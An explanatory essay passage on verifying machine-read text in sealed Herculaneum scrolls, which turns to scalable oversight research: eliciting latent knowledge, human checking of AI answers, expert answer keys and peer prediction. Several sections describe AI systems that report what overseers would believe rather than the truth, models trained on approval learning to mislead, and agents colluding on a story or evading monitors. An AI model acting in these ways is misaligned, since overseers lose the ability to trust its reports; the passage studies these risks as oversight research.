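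Vito Mocella's team in 2015 and Inna Bukreeva's in 2016 claimed to have read letters in rolled scrolls, before anyone used machine learning for it. Both used phase-contrast imaging, which records how a material bends X-rays as well as how much it absorbs. Parsons and colleagues write that the technique led to no further discoveries or continuing scholarship. They are not neutral, because they claim credit for the first substantial text, and a lack of follow-up doesn't prove the earlier readings wrong.

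The pixels in those studies were 46 to 47 micrometres wide, roughly five to nine times the thickness of the ink, which is another, physical reason for caution. Using phase contrast was still a sound idea. It provides most of the contrast in the 2026 scans, whose voxels (the small cubes that make up a 3D image) are almost 20 times narrower than those pixels.

### From scan to transcription

Angelotti and colleagues placed each scroll in a fitted nylon case and scanned it in Grenoble at a synchrotron, a particle accelerator that produces intense X-rays. The scan of one scroll, with voxels 2.4 micrometres wide, takes up about 20 terabytes.

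Software then has to find the papyrus sheet, which winds around itself many times and is often crushed. A neural network marks the voxels that probably belong to the writing surface, and a tracing program fits a mesh of small four-sided cells to them. People compare the mesh with the scan and correct it where it doesn't follow the sheet. Each of the 31 surviving turns of PHerc. 1667 ("PHerc." is short for Herculaneum papyrus) took about 25 hours of manual work, or nearly 800 hours in all.

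A mistake at this stage can produce false text even if the ink detector is right about every spot. If the mesh slips from one turn of the scroll to the next in the middle of a column, the flattened picture will join the left half of some lines to the right half of others.

Once the mesh fits, software flattens it and samples the scan at 65 depths around the surface, covering about 0.15 mm. A second network processes this stack in small blocks and estimates where there is ink. The estimates form an ink map, which papyrologists transcribe with their usual underdots and brackets. Angelotti and colleagues used no AI tools to read, interpret or translate the Greek.

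### A known-answer test on opened fragments

The pieces that broke off during old attempts at unrolling have exposed writing. Their ink stands out clearly from the charred papyrus in infrared light, so a photograph can serve as ground truth. Parsons and colleagues made X-ray scans of four such fragments, aligned infrared photographs with the scans, and trained networks to predict the ink from the scans alone. They divided each surface into a top and a bottom half, which gave eight regions. Each of eight models was trained on seven regions and tested on the remaining one, so it couldn't repeat labels it had memorized.

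The models found 41% of the inked pixels and wrongly marked 5.1% of the blank ones as ink. The figures from Parsons and colleagues imply that ink covers about 15% of the surface. In an area of 10,000 pixels, the models would then find about 600 of the 1,470 inked pixels and also mark about 435 blank ones, so roughly two marks in five would be wrong. Parsons and colleagues take the eightfold difference between 41% and 5.1% as a sign of accurate detection without significant hallucination, but that comparison doesn't account for how much more blank papyrus there is than ink.

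Because readable letters matter more than pixel-level accuracy, the researchers gave the output to a Herculaneum papyrologist who didn't know these fragments. They then compared the papyrologist's transcription with one made from the infrared photographs. The counts below are calculated from the rates they published.

| Fragment | Letters in the infrared photograph | Read correctly | Read wrongly |
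|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 | 6 | 7 |
| 2 | 59 | 24 | 13 |
| 3 | 15 | 7 | 0 |
| 4 | 25 | 16 | 3 |
| All | 125 | 53 | 23 |

Overall, recall was 0.42 (53 of 125) and the false positive rate was 0.18 (23 of 125). The false positive rate seems low because the researchers divided the errors by all the letters on the fragments. Of the 76 letters the papyrologist read, 23 (30%) were wrong. On the first fragment, the papyrologist read more letters incorrectly than correctly.

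These figures are hard to reconcile with the researchers' statement that the method "does not hallucinate or generate substantial false positives that would mislead scholarly interpretation". They defend it by saying that the wrong letters appeared where there was a real letter, and that most arose because only some of its strokes had shown up. In this style of Greek handwriting, for example, a round epsilon (Є) without its middle bar looks like a sigma (C). In that case the detector would have missed some ink, and the papyrologist would have supplied the wrong letter.

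That is a milder fault than adding letters to blank papyrus, and better ink detection would fix it. But for someone using the transcription, a sigma that should be an epsilon is wrong whatever caused it. Parsons and colleagues also scored strictly, counting letters the papyrologist had marked as doubtful. Leaving those out would have improved the result, but their table doesn't show by how much.

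The test was easier than reading a sealed scroll in one respect. Each model had trained on the other half of the same fragment, with the same ink and probably the same scribe, whereas a sealed scroll has no exposed half to train on.

### What a small window prevents

An ink detector that had learned what Greek letters look like could turn a smudge into an alpha, just as a network that has learned what brains look like can add a convincing groove to an MRI scan. Angelotti and colleagues try to prevent this by limiting what their detector receives. It processes one square of papyrus at a time, about 0.6 mm on each side, and estimates only where the ink is. Its training data includes no letter names, words or transcriptions.

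If a letter is 1.5 mm across, the window covers about a sixth of its area. To invent the whole letter, the detector would have to mark false strokes that fit together across several windows, with little information about what it had marked elsewhere. The *FAQ* from Vesuvius Challenge, the organization behind most of this work, describes hallucination as a risk for models trained on letterforms.

The small window makes a detector unlikely to invent whole letters, but smaller errors can still change a text. A 0.6 mm window can hold part of a stroke, so a detector can learn that strokes usually continue and fill in a real gap. Papyrus consists of horizontal and vertical fibers, and if a detector mistakes a horizontal fiber for ink at the top of an I, the reader sees a T.

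A small window doesn't prevent memorization either. The fibers at each spot form a distinctive pattern, and a model trained there can learn to return the label that went with that pattern. If a person labeled a letter there by mistake, the model will reproduce the mistake. The current contest rules, in Vesuvius Challenge's *Open Prizes*, therefore forbid any overlap between the training areas and the areas shown in a result.

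Keeping Greek out of the detector also makes readable text stronger evidence. Ithaca was trained to produce fluent Greek, so fluent Greek from Ithaca is weak evidence. If a detector trained only on ink and papyrus marks thousands of spots that form a sensible sentence, the sense must have come from the scroll or from the people who labeled and read it.

### One papyrus is not like another

A detector trained on fragments works on a sealed scroll only if the ink looks similar in both, and a small experiment on surface relief suggests that it may not. In *Ink Detection from Surface Topography of the Herculaneum Papyri*, Angelotti, Nicolardi and colleagues (2026) tested whether surface shape alone can reveal ink. They measured the height of the papyrus around 16 letters on three opened papyri, using an optical instrument that took a reading every 0.34 micrometres. They then trained a network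 on the height maps and compared its output with ink they had outlined on ordinary photographs.

They measured overlap with the Dice score, which is twice the area two outlines share divided by the sum of their areas. If each outline covers 100 pixels and they share 89, the score is 0.89. The median score on letters held out of training was also 0.89, so the relief carries information about the ink.

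As the researchers made the height maps coarser, the score fell from 0.75 at about 1 micrometre to 0.52 at about 2, then leveled off just below 0.5. Little signal may remain at that level, because marking every pixel as ink would score 0.46 if ink covered 30% of the picture. Relief alone is therefore unlikely to explain what detectors find in scans with 2.4-micrometre voxels, which also record what lies below the surface.

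The researchers also trained on two papyri and tested on the third. The median was 0.76 for one papyrus and 0.82 for another, but only 0.48 for PHerc. 500P2. Each papyrus supplied four or five samples, so these figures are rough, but they show that a detector can do well on familiar ink and poorly on a new papyrus, even with extremely fine measurements.

In March 2023, the investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross and the computer scientist Brent Seales launched the Vesuvius Challenge, which published scans of closed scrolls and offered prizes for reading them. Hundreds of teams built ink detectors for the opened fragments. The best detectors worked very well on the fragments but at first seemed not to work on the scrolls.

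Casey Handmer, a contestant, stared at flattened scans for hours and noticed a texture like cracked mud, which in one place formed part of a letter. Luke Farritor, a student, labeled more of this "crackle" and trained a model on it. The model found more crackle, which he added to the labels. Eventually a word appeared, *porphyras*, which means "purple". According to Vesuvius Challenge's *First word discovered in unopened Herculaneum scroll by 21yo computer science student* (2023), papyrologists working independently marked 13 letters in Farritor's image, with varying confidence.

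Chance is a poor explanation for that word. There are about 110 billion strings of eight Greek letters. If 100,000 of them counted as words, a random string would be a word about once in 1.1 million tries. One papyrologist put dots under three of the eight letters. Allowing three possible readings for each of those raises the odds to about one in 41,000. A chance match is still unlikely, since contestants had so far found few legible strings. The calculation doesn't rule out that someone who expected a word traced it into the training labels.

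Another student, Youssef Nader, then used a different method to find the same word and produced a clearer image. The Challenge's announcement calls this an independent discovery, but it also reports that Nader had seen Farritor's early results and chose the same area because of them. The two methods agreed, but Nader may also have known what to expect.

### The 2023 Grand Prize

The main prize required much more text. Under the rules in the Vesuvius Challenge's *$700k/$100k/$50k Grand Prize (Dec 31)*, an entry had to contain four passages of at least 140 characters, with at least 85% of each legible. A letter counted only if readers could identify it without relying on context. The text also had to be linguistically plausible. The organizers strongly discouraged detector windows larger than 0.5 mm and asked entrants to explain how they had guarded against hallucination.

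The rule about single letters was meant to keep the readers' knowledge of Greek from affecting the count. Youtie held that nobody can be sure of a damaged letter without guessing the word, so he would have doubted that readers could fully follow the rule.

Nader, Farritor and Julian Schilliger, a robotics student, won the $700,000 with 15 columns of text from PHerc. Paris. 4, a scroll kept in Paris. Vesuvius Challenge (2024) reports a total of more than 2,000 characters, from about 5% of the scroll. The unknown author discusses pleasure and argues that scarce foods are not necessarily more pleasant than plentiful ones.

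Papyrologists reviewed the entries independently, without knowing who had made them, and each recovered more text from the winning entry than from any other. EduceLab's *Vesuvius Challenge grand prize winners announced*, from Seales's laboratory at the University of Kentucky, adds that the papyrologists assessed every letter shape. A technical team studied the code, reran it and obtained similar images. This is good evidence that nobody had hidden a prepared picture in the software, although a rerun can't expose an honest mistake.

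Comparing entries was more informative. Teams using different models and training labels had produced extremely similar images of the same area, so the text probably didn't come from a quirk of any one model. But the contest had encouraged teams to share methods, and they all used the same scan and flattened surfaces, supplied by the organizers. An error in the scan or the surfaces would have affected every entry. Schilliger's own program reduced the risk of a surface error by retracing some of the surfaces, and the writing reappeared.

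None of these checks produced an error rate. "85% legible" means that readers could name the letters, not that they named them correctly. A papyrologist had named letters on the opened fragments with some confidence, and infrared photographs then showed which were wrong, but no such photograph existed for the inside of the scroll.

### Training a model on its own output

To find the first word, Nader relied on labels that did not come from photographs. He adapted a detector trained on labeled fragments to the scroll, and it produced a few faint shapes. Where a shape looked like part of a letter, he traced it, used the tracing as a label for the next model, and repeated the process. He eventually dropped the fragment labels altogether. Labels taken from a model's own earlier output, usually after a person has selected them, are called pseudo-labels.

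Suppose a person accepts 100 patches as ink and 80 of them really are. The next model is trained to detect the features those 100 patches share. If the 20 mistakes are random specks, they have little in common, so the model can learn to ignore them and become more accurate than its labels. But if all 20 are fiber edges that resemble strokes, the model learns to mark fiber edges as ink. It marks more of them, the strokes look more complete, and the person accepts them for the next round.

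The picture gets clearer in both cases, so clearer letters are not enough to show that the method is working. The risk resembles "Einstein from noise", where software kept the noise images that best matched a portrait and their average reproduced it. Here a person keeps the shapes that best match Greek letters. The risk remains even if the detector's window is too small to hold a letter, because the person who chooses its labels looks at whole letters.

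In *Label the Invisible*, Duiunova, Halchynska and colleagues describe the process on PHerc. 172, a scroll in Oxford. They began with the Grand Prize model and retrained it on traces that matched expected Greek letterforms, and a specialist in ancient Greek checked every label. For one round, they also filled in the missing parts of incomplete letters. The output became much noisier, and they abandoned the idea, noting that such labels might teach a model to hallucinate ink.

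The researchers report that the number of identifiable letters rose from 169 to 368 over three rounds. Part of this increase comes from counting letters on 15 pieces of the scroll instead of the original eight. On those eight, the count rose from 169 to 255. The model had trained on most of them, so it may have memorized some of the letters. On a piece the researchers held out of training, the count rose from 17 to 31, but that piece overlapped substantially with a labeled neighbor.

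Some letters changed after retraining. For example, a sequence that the team had read as ΛΟΠΧ became ΛΟΤΟC. This is reassuring, because a process that only confirmed its own earlier readings would not have discarded one. But at least one of the two readings is wrong, and the team had no ground truth to show whether the newer one is right.

Angelotti, Parsons and colleagues had a better starting point for PHerc. 1667 because a detector trained on infrared labels from opened fragments found the first traces of ink before it had trained on the scroll itself. They then ran five rounds of pseudo-labeling on three columns.

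The team ran an ablation, an experiment that changes one factor and keeps the rest fixed, to find out what the added labels contributed. They trained five models from the same starting weights for the same number of steps, each on the labels from a different round. All the labels came from one part of the scroll. When the team applied the models to a column that none had trained on, the models trained on larger label sets made more text visible.

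This design rules out memorization of the test column and longer training of the later models as explanations. But the column had no reference labels, and the researchers judged the results by eye. The extra strokes could be real ink or false ink that looks more convincing. If they form sensible Greek, that is evidence that they are real, but it doesn't show how often the letters are wrong.

An opened fragment could provide a check on pseudo-labeling. Researchers could hide its infrared photograph, run five rounds of pseudo-labeling as if the fragment were sealed, and then compare each round's output with the photograph. If the number of wrong letters rose with each round, pseudo-labeling would be reinforcing the model's mistakes.

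The rules for the 2027 prizes would also make such mistakes easier to trace. Contestants who use pseudo-labels must publish the labels and the model from every round, so that others can see when a doubtful letter first appeared and whether a person or a model put it there. They must also test their method on data with a known answer. Contestants may now use larger windows, but only if they demonstrate that the text is not hallucinated.

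### A finer scan of the same scroll

The strongest test of the 2023 reading came from rescanning the scroll, PHerc. Paris. 4, at higher resolution. The winners had used a scan with voxels 7.91 micrometres wide. Angelotti, Parsons and colleagues scanned the scroll with voxels 2.4 micrometres wide, about 36 of which fit in each old one. In the new scan, ink appears as bright flakes several voxels across on the papyrus. A person can see them in a slice of the scan without an ink detector.

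The team mapped these deposits onto the flattened surface, where they lined up with the writing in the 2023 image. If the earlier models had been turning fibers into letters, the finer scan should have shown bare papyrus where those letters appeared. The finer scan also uses X-rays, but it records details too small for the old scan, so its null space is smaller.

The researchers show that the old and new images agree by printing them together and magnifying matching details, but they give no overlap score or count of letters that changed. A reader can see that the text is broadly the same, but not whether 1% or 10% of the 2023 letters were wrong. Papyrologists who had never seen the 2023 text could provide that number by transcribing the new image from scratch.

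The new image also depends partly on earlier work. The team used another detector to bring out the strokes, and to make its training labels, an expert clicked on a few places with visible ink. Software then scored every part of the scan by how closely it resembled those places. The team multiplied this score by that of a separate detector, which had been trained on earlier ink annotations from eight scrolls, including PHerc. Paris. 4 itself. A place became a label only if the product was above 0.5.

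Suppose a real flake of ink scores 0.9 for resemblance but only 0.2 on the second detector, because earlier annotators had missed ink like it. The product is 0.18, so the flake gets no label. The new image may therefore omit some of the same ink as the old one, making the two look more alike than they should. The procedure was less likely to repeat the old annotations' false strokes than their omissions. If they contained a false stroke on bare papyrus, the second detector might score it 0.9, but a resemblance score of 0.2 would keep it out. Some false strokes could still get through, because the last round of training used labels from the detector's own output.

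Anyone can avoid this problem by looking at the scan itself, which is public. The flakes visible in the scan are better evidence than agreement between detectors, because they don't depend on what any model learned.

The test was possible only because the ink in this scroll is unusually easy to see. Angelotti, Parsons and colleagues write that in many cases software can't reliably pick out ink in a scan directly, and they had to use the small-window detector for PHerc. 1667 and PHerc. 139. A detector that works on this scroll may make more mistakes on scrolls with fainter ink, where nobody can yet check it this way.

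The missing title of PHerc. Paris. 4 is another modest reason for confidence in the text recovered from the scroll. The organizers know roughly where the title should be and offer $50,000 for finding it, but nobody has detected ink there. A method that readily produced false letters would probably have produced a title by now.

### What "complete" means for PHerc. 1667

In June 2026, Angelotti, Parsons and colleagues announced the first complete reading of a rolled Herculaneum papyrus, PHerc. 1667. Several earlier attempts to open the scroll had reduced its diameter from 4.9 to 2 cm and more than halved its weight. The remaining piece is 8 cm high, compared with 19 to 24 cm for a full scroll, and holds the lower parts of 22 columns.

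The team unwrapped 1,231 square centimetres of papyrus, of which papyrologists identified about 860 as preserved writing surface. On 33 of these, or about 4%, they could see traces of ink but couldn't decipher them securely. "Complete" means they examined the whole surviving surface, even though they couldn't read every letter. For the first four columns, the transcription records only traces.

Nine papyrologists produced the transcription, and a reading had to meet three criteria:

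1. The mesh had to follow the papyrus layer closely in the scan.
2. The letter shapes had to stay the same when the team repeated the rendering or the ink detection.
3. Papyrologists had to endorse the reading independently or settle it by consensus.

The first criterion addresses the risk of joining lines from different turns of the scroll. The second removes unstable shapes, but a detector that consistently mistakes a certain kind of fiber for ink will still pass it. For the third, independent endorsement is stronger evidence than consensus, because one confident reader can persuade the rest in a discussion. The researchers don't say how many readings they settled by each method.

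The people who checked the text were also closer to the project than the 2023 judges were to the contestants. The nine papyrologists appear to have co-authored the paper, and the Vesuvius Challenge says its own team did nearly all the work behind the 2026 results. Other scholars discussed the preliminary text at a conference in Naples that June, and the published notes include some of their suggestions.

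Those notes record doubts about the readings. In column 10, the translation has "fear", with a note that the word might be "god". In Greek the two words, *deos* and *theos*, differ only in the first letter. The general subject is more certain than any one such word, because many lines support it. The text is about ethics, and apparently about whether people can become morally perfect. Its apparent last column names Aristocreon, a Stoic philosopher, and the vocabulary also suggests a Stoic author. No one has found the title or the author's name.

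It may be possible to estimate an error rate for this scroll. The team also scanned part of it with voxels of about 1.1 micrometres and could then read passages that had been illegible. If papyrologists transcribed the same lines from both scans, without seeing their earlier transcriptions, they could count how many letters read from the coarser scan conflict with those read from the finer one.

### The title of PHerc. 139

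In another closed scroll, PHerc. 139, the team found a title near the center, where the text ends and scribes usually repeated the title. They read it as "Philodemus, *On Gods*, Book 8". The ink map is less distinct than those for the other two scrolls. Its strokes are broad, rounded and broken, and the researchers treat their outlines as approximate guides to where the ink is. The editors also had to restore three letters of the author's name.

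The parts of this title are not equally certain. Philodemus is by far the most common author in the library, and another scroll preserves the first book of his *On Gods*. A papyrologist would consider both his name and that title early on, which makes them easy to recognize but also easy to read into blurred strokes. But phrases elsewhere in this scroll, including "without providence" and "invisible entities", suit a work about the gods and so support the title.

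Scholars had securely identified only Book 1 under this title, but they now infer that the work had at least eight books. They base this on a single letter, an eta with a line above it, which is how a Greek scribe wrote the number 8. The rest of the text can't confirm the number, because a discussion of the gods could belong to any book of the work. A finer scan of the small area around the letter might confirm it.

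## Experiments with overseers who cannot check the answer

A finer scan can show whether a letter in a Herculaneum scroll is really ink. People who oversee AI systems often have no comparable way to check an answer they doubt. But unlike a scanner, the system that gave the answer may have worked out the truth. Getting it to report that truth is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) uses a story about a diamond to explain why this is hard.

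### The guarded diamond

An AI system runs a vault full of machinery for stopping thieves. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show after a given sequence of actions. People can't follow the complicated sequences, so they judge each one by its predicted video. The system then carries out a sequence whose video looks good.

A video of a diamond on its pedestal would look the same if a thief had swapped the diamond for a fake or tampered with the camera. In this report's terms, the difference between a safe diamond and a stolen one can lie in the camera's null space.

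To forecast correctly what a tampered camera will show, the predictor has to account for the tampering, so its calculations must include the tampering even if the footage doesn't reveal it. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider adding a second output, the reporter, which uses the same calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

Developers have to train the reporter on questions with known answers. They can get these from simple scenes in which a weak AI runs the vault and people can see everything that happens. Suppose they collect 1,000 such scenes. Two very different reporters would answer correctly on all of them:

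- A direct translator puts the predictor's own account of the vault into human terms. If the predictor keeps track of what is at every position in the room, the translator finds the diamond's position and reports it.
- A human simulator uses only the actions and the predicted video, and works out what a person who saw them would conclude.

The translator and the simulator both score 1,000 out of 1,000, so the training data don't favor the translator. Their answers differ only when a person would be fooled. If a thief has left a convincing fake, the translator answers "no" and the simulator answers "yes". If people mislabeled ten of the scenes, the data would favor a simulator that copied their mistakes, because it would still score 1,000 while the translator would score 990.

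More cameras would help, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to rely on them. A capable enough security system might find a plan that fakes the view from every camera, and people would have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from it.

The diamond story is a thought experiment with an unusual standard of proof. One side proposes a training method, and the other looks for any coherent case, however unlikely, in which it would fail. The story therefore shows that training on easy questions doesn't guarantee honest answers to hard ones, but not that real systems become human simulators. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible that direct translation is the most natural thing for a reporter to learn. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* continues the work using the same diamond example, and other researchers try to turn a model's internal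 activity into text.

### People who check a system's answers

A reporter that tells people what they would have believed anyway is only as good as their judgment. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) measured how well people judge answers in fields they don't know. They used two-answer questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants knew that the AI system was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". It was right on 75% of the questions.

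In the main experiment, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they first gave a probability for each answer. They then read GPT-4's answer and its argument, and gave new probabilities. Finally they spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without using other AI systems, and gave their final probabilities. Half of them also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them test its own answer.

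Participants who had only GPT-4's answer were right 74% of the time, and those who also had its research questions were right 73%. Copying GPT-4's answers would have scored 75% without the roughly 16 hours of research. The questions may not have been good enough to help, since experts judged that only about 40% of them would lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

More worryingly, participants in both groups were on average more confident in GPT-4's answer after the online research than before it, even on questions GPT-4 had got wrong. This also happened in a second wave, in which participants earned $15 for each correct answer.

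Checking can have this effect because an argument for a wrong answer may consist mostly of true statements. Suppose an argument makes five claims that a reader can look up, and one is false. A reader who checks three at random has a 40% chance of missing the false one, and would then see three true claims supporting a wrong answer.

A single reader who becomes more confident this way need not be biased, since confirmed claims are a good reason to trust an argument a little more. But across many wrong answers, sound research should lower confidence on average. Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise in confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favor information that supports what one already believes. Misleading sources may also have contributed. GPT-4 had presumably learned from many of the same web pages, so where it was wrong, the pages may have misled readers too.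 In that case, the research was not a fully independent check on its answers.

Ten other people answered the same questions with online research alone and were right 73% of the time. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, though two others scored 50% and 58%. The comparison is rough because this group had only ten people, but it gives no sign that people did better with GPT-4's answers than with online research alone.

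In an earlier experiment, 192 people each answered four questions and could ask a chatbot about them. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, still below the chatbot's 75%. They resisted its mistakes to some extent. Someone who began with 50% confidence in the chatbot's answer would typically have ended at about 82% when the answer was right and 69% when it was wrong.

Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations in which someone reached the right answer although the chatbot had originally been wrong. In 20, the chatbot gave the right answer this time. In 40, the participant drew out a contradiction, pieced together the answer from several replies, or both. Catching contradictions takes skill, but it would not work against a system that was consistently wrong or that deceived people competently.

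These results are less encouraging than those of Samuel Bowman and colleagues, who reported in 2022 that people working with a chatbot did better than people or the chatbot alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed those data and found that on factual questions, people who had more than one exchange with the chatbot were less likely to answer correctly. They suggest that many participants answered the questions they knew and copied the chatbot on the rest.

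That strategy can look like good oversight even though the person never evaluates an answer. If the person knows the answer to 30% of the questions, and the chatbot is right 70% of the time on both those questions and the rest, the pair will score 30% + 0.7 × 70% = 79%. The advantage over the chatbot alone disappears once the chatbot correctly answers every question the person can.

Both new experiments tested simple forms of help on two-option questions with older models. In the 2026 conference version, Recchia and colleagues write that their results provide little evidence about the promise of scalable oversight more broadly. The results do show that a proposed method should have to beat plain copying.

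### Training for approval

Human mistakes matter more when developers use people's ratings to train a model, because the training then rewards whatever people approve of. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues reported that such training made answers more convincing without making them more correct. Readers who had only a few minutes to check each answer accepted wrong answers more often after the model's training, by 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and 18 on programming tasks.

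People often cited the result as showing that ordinary training teaches models to mislead. A 2025 re-examination on LessWrong, *Is the evidence in "Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" valid?*, found serious bugs in the code that had made the training unrealistic and easy to exploit. A corrected version of one of the experiments did not support the original claim. Training on approval still gives a model no reason to prefer a correct answer to an equally convincing wrong one, but the 2024 figures are poor evidence of how often this leads to misleading answers in practice.

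### When the answer key is expert opinion

Specialists should be harder to mislead than freelancers, but on some questions specialists disagree with each other. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) encountered such disagreement in *TASTE*, when they tested whether AI models can judge proposals for AI safety research. A typical proposal is to study whether an AI system can evade its monitors more easily if it can observe them at work. Nobody knows how valuable such a project will be, so Baig and colleagues used the opinions of ten safety researchers as the answer key.

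An AI model wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. Four researchers independently scored each proposal from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. To see how far a judgment was shared, Baig and colleagues compared it with the judgments of the other pair, who could not have been influenced by the same discussion.

Before the discussions, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, hardly more than chance. After discussion, agreement over all the revised judgments was 49%. It reached 68% only for judgments that a researcher held with strong confidence after discussion. Baig and colleagues kept those judgments, required a gap of at least two points between the scores, and limited how often a proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs. They estimate that another researcher would match the answer key on these pairs 77%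 of the time.

The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched it 60% of the time. The other models were not clearly better than chance. With 92 pairs, chance alone can easily produce any score between 40% and 60%. Fable 5 reached 60% only at its maximum reasoning effort and scored 48% at low effort. Baig and colleagues also had the models score one proposal at a time, and Fable 5 was the only model that improved with more reasoning in both formats.

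Some of the models' failures have identifiable causes. Reversing the order of two proposals changed the models' probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Against their instructions, models also paid too much attention to how well a proposal answered the question it was written for. On the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question, hiding the question raised accuracy by 17 points.

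The comparison also favored the humans, because only they conferred. In a LessWrong discussion of *TASTE*, a coauthor agreed that it would be more precise to say the models did worse than pairs of researchers who had talked to each other.

A simple calculation gives an idea of what the answer key is worth. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, and that each expert independently picks it with probability q. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong:

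agreement = q² + (1 - q)²

Agreement of 77% then means q is about 0.87. Even a perfect judge would match an expert's label only about 87% of the time, because the expert would be wrong in the remaining cases. A model that matched 60% of the labels would pick the better proposal about 64% of the time. For the unfiltered judgments, with 53% agreement, q is only about 0.62, so an answer key made from single opinions would be wrong more than a third of the time.

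The calculation assumes that experts make independent mistakes. If they share a prejudice, such as a preference for fashionable methods, they can agree and all be wrong, just as editors can agree on restoring a familiar formula to an inscription that never contained it. Ten researchers from two organizations may well share prejudices. The calculation also assumes that one proposal in each pair is better. Of the disagreements that Baig and colleagues analyzed, 17% arose because someone had misread the proposal, which a second reading can fix. Another 21% arose because researchers weighted importance, novelty and feasibility differently, and there may be no correct weighting. A further 23% arose from different expectations about how AI systems will behave, which only experiments can settle.

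Filtering for confidence and large score gaps makes the labels more reliable, but it drops the hard cases, where an overseer needs the most help. A model that passed the test would have shown only that it can recognize differences that confident experts consider obvious.

Some kinds of research judgment have a better answer key. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) scores models by the results of the experiments they design. In each of eight AI research tasks, the model under test decides which experiments to run, and a separate program writes the code, using the same program for every model. The best human expert needed 2.3 times as much computing time as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, to reach the same result (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

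The two tests don't contradict each other, because designing experiments for a fixed problem and choosing which safety project to fund are different skills. But they suggest caution about reading a low score on *TASTE* as poor judgment. A model has beaten the experts on a task where outcomes could show who was right. When opinions are the only standard, a low score could mean that the model is wrong, that the experts are wrong, or that they want different things.

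### Ruling out one wrong answer

Experts who can't name the right answer may still recognize a wrong one. A heart specialist may not know what a patient has, but can say it isn't heart disease. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2026) calls such a judgment a complementary label and shows how to estimate a model's accuracy from these labels alone.

Suppose each question on a multiple-choice test has K options, one of them right. An expert rules out one wrong option on each question, and each of the K - 1 wrong options is equally likely to be ruled out. Let a be the model's unknown accuracy and m the share of questions on which the model chose the option that the expert ruled out.

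When the model is right, its choice can't be the one ruled out, because experts rule out only wrong options. When it is wrong, which happens in a share 1 - a of cases, it has chosen one of the K - 1 wrong options, and the expert rules out that one with probability 1/(K - 1). Therefore

m = (1 - a)/(K - 1), which gives a = 1 - (K - 1)m.

With four options and m = 0.10, accuracy is 1 - 3 × 0.10 = 70%. Out of 100 answers, the experts have caught 10 mistakes, and the formula adds the 20 they are expected to have missed. The formula doesn't identify those 20, so an overseer learns how far to trust the model in general but not which of the 90 remaining answers to reject.

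Weak labels carry less information, so the overseer needs more of them. Based on the formula's sampling error, an equally precise estimate takes (K - 2 + a)/a times as many complementary labels as ordinary ones. At an accuracy of 70%, the ratio is about 3.9 for four options and 12.4 for ten. With two options, the ratio is 1 because ruling out the wrong answer identifies the right one.

The estimate depends heavily on experts ruling out wrong options at random. In practice, people prefer to rule out the most obviously absurd option, which a good model is also unlikely to pick. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time and otherwise always picks the most tempting wrong option. If experts rule out that option only 10% of the time, instead of the third expected under random choice, m is 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 and the formula gives an accuracy of 91%. If they rule it out 60% of the time, m is 0.18 and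 the estimate falls to 46%.

An overseer can avoid this by choosing the option before choosing the expert. A computer picks one of the four diagnoses at random and sends it to a specialist in that field, who says only whether it is right. A "no" gives the overseer a complementary label on a randomly chosen wrong option, and a "yes" gives an ordinary label. The paper includes two estimators that combine both kinds of label.

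Random selection doesn't protect against experts who are wrong. If they reject the right answer in 5% of the cases where they rule something out, and choose at random otherwise, m rises from 0.10 to 0.13 in the same example, and the estimated accuracy drops from 70% to 61%. The method also needs a list of options that contains the right answer. A diagnosis can often be put in that form, but a research proposal or a long report usually can't.

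### Judging people by their predictions of each other

Peer prediction does without the expert. Qiu, Carroll and Allen introduce it in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* with a puzzle about how many times a circle of radius 1 turns as it rolls once around the outside of a circle of radius 3. The answer is 4, rather than the obvious 3 (the ratio of the radii), because going around the large circle adds a turn. The puzzle appeared in a 1982 US college entrance test, and the person who set it got the answer wrong.

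Suppose Alice and Bob each give an answer and guess what the other will say. Alice answers 4 and guesses that Bob will say 3. Bob answers 3 and guesses that Alice will say 3. Alice's guess is right and Bob's is wrong, so the method rates Alice as the stronger expert. Whoever runs the test doesn't need to know any geometry. The idea is that someone who knows more can work out what a less informed person will think, but not the other way around.

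Someone can know what others think and still be wrong. If Dan is convinced that the answer is 7 and knows that most people say 3, he will beat Bob in the same way. The method has a mathematical guarantee only under strong assumptions, which Qiu and colleagues spell out: everyone must answer honestly, start from the same background beliefs and draw the best possible conclusions from what they know. Those assumptions rule out someone like Dan, but also most real people and AI systems.

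Honesty is a particular problem if developers use the method to train AI systems. Suppose a system earns a reward for predicting others and for being hard to predict. It can then predict the others as well as possible and answer the actual questions at random.

A second version removes this loophole by asking Alice and Bob for only one report each. A third participant, Carol, reads Alice's report and earns a reward for accurately predicting Bob's. Alice scores higher the more her report helps Carol. A random answer would not help Carol, so Alice does better by revealing what she knows.

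This version also has weaknesses. If only Alice knows a fact, revealing it won't help Carol predict Bob, so Alice gains nothing by mentioning it. The three could also agree on a story and repeat it. Qiu and colleagues propose using a large and varied group, including people, so that nobody can be sure of being the only one who knows something and it is harder to agree on a story. They describe this as a rule of thumb rather than a robust solution.

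Variety may be hard to achieve with AI systems because many of them learn from similar data. Ten models that have learned the same mistake will predict one another's answers very well without colluding. The method is weakest when only one participant knows a fact, which is where an overseer has the most to learn from a superior system.

### Debate over a text the judge cannot read

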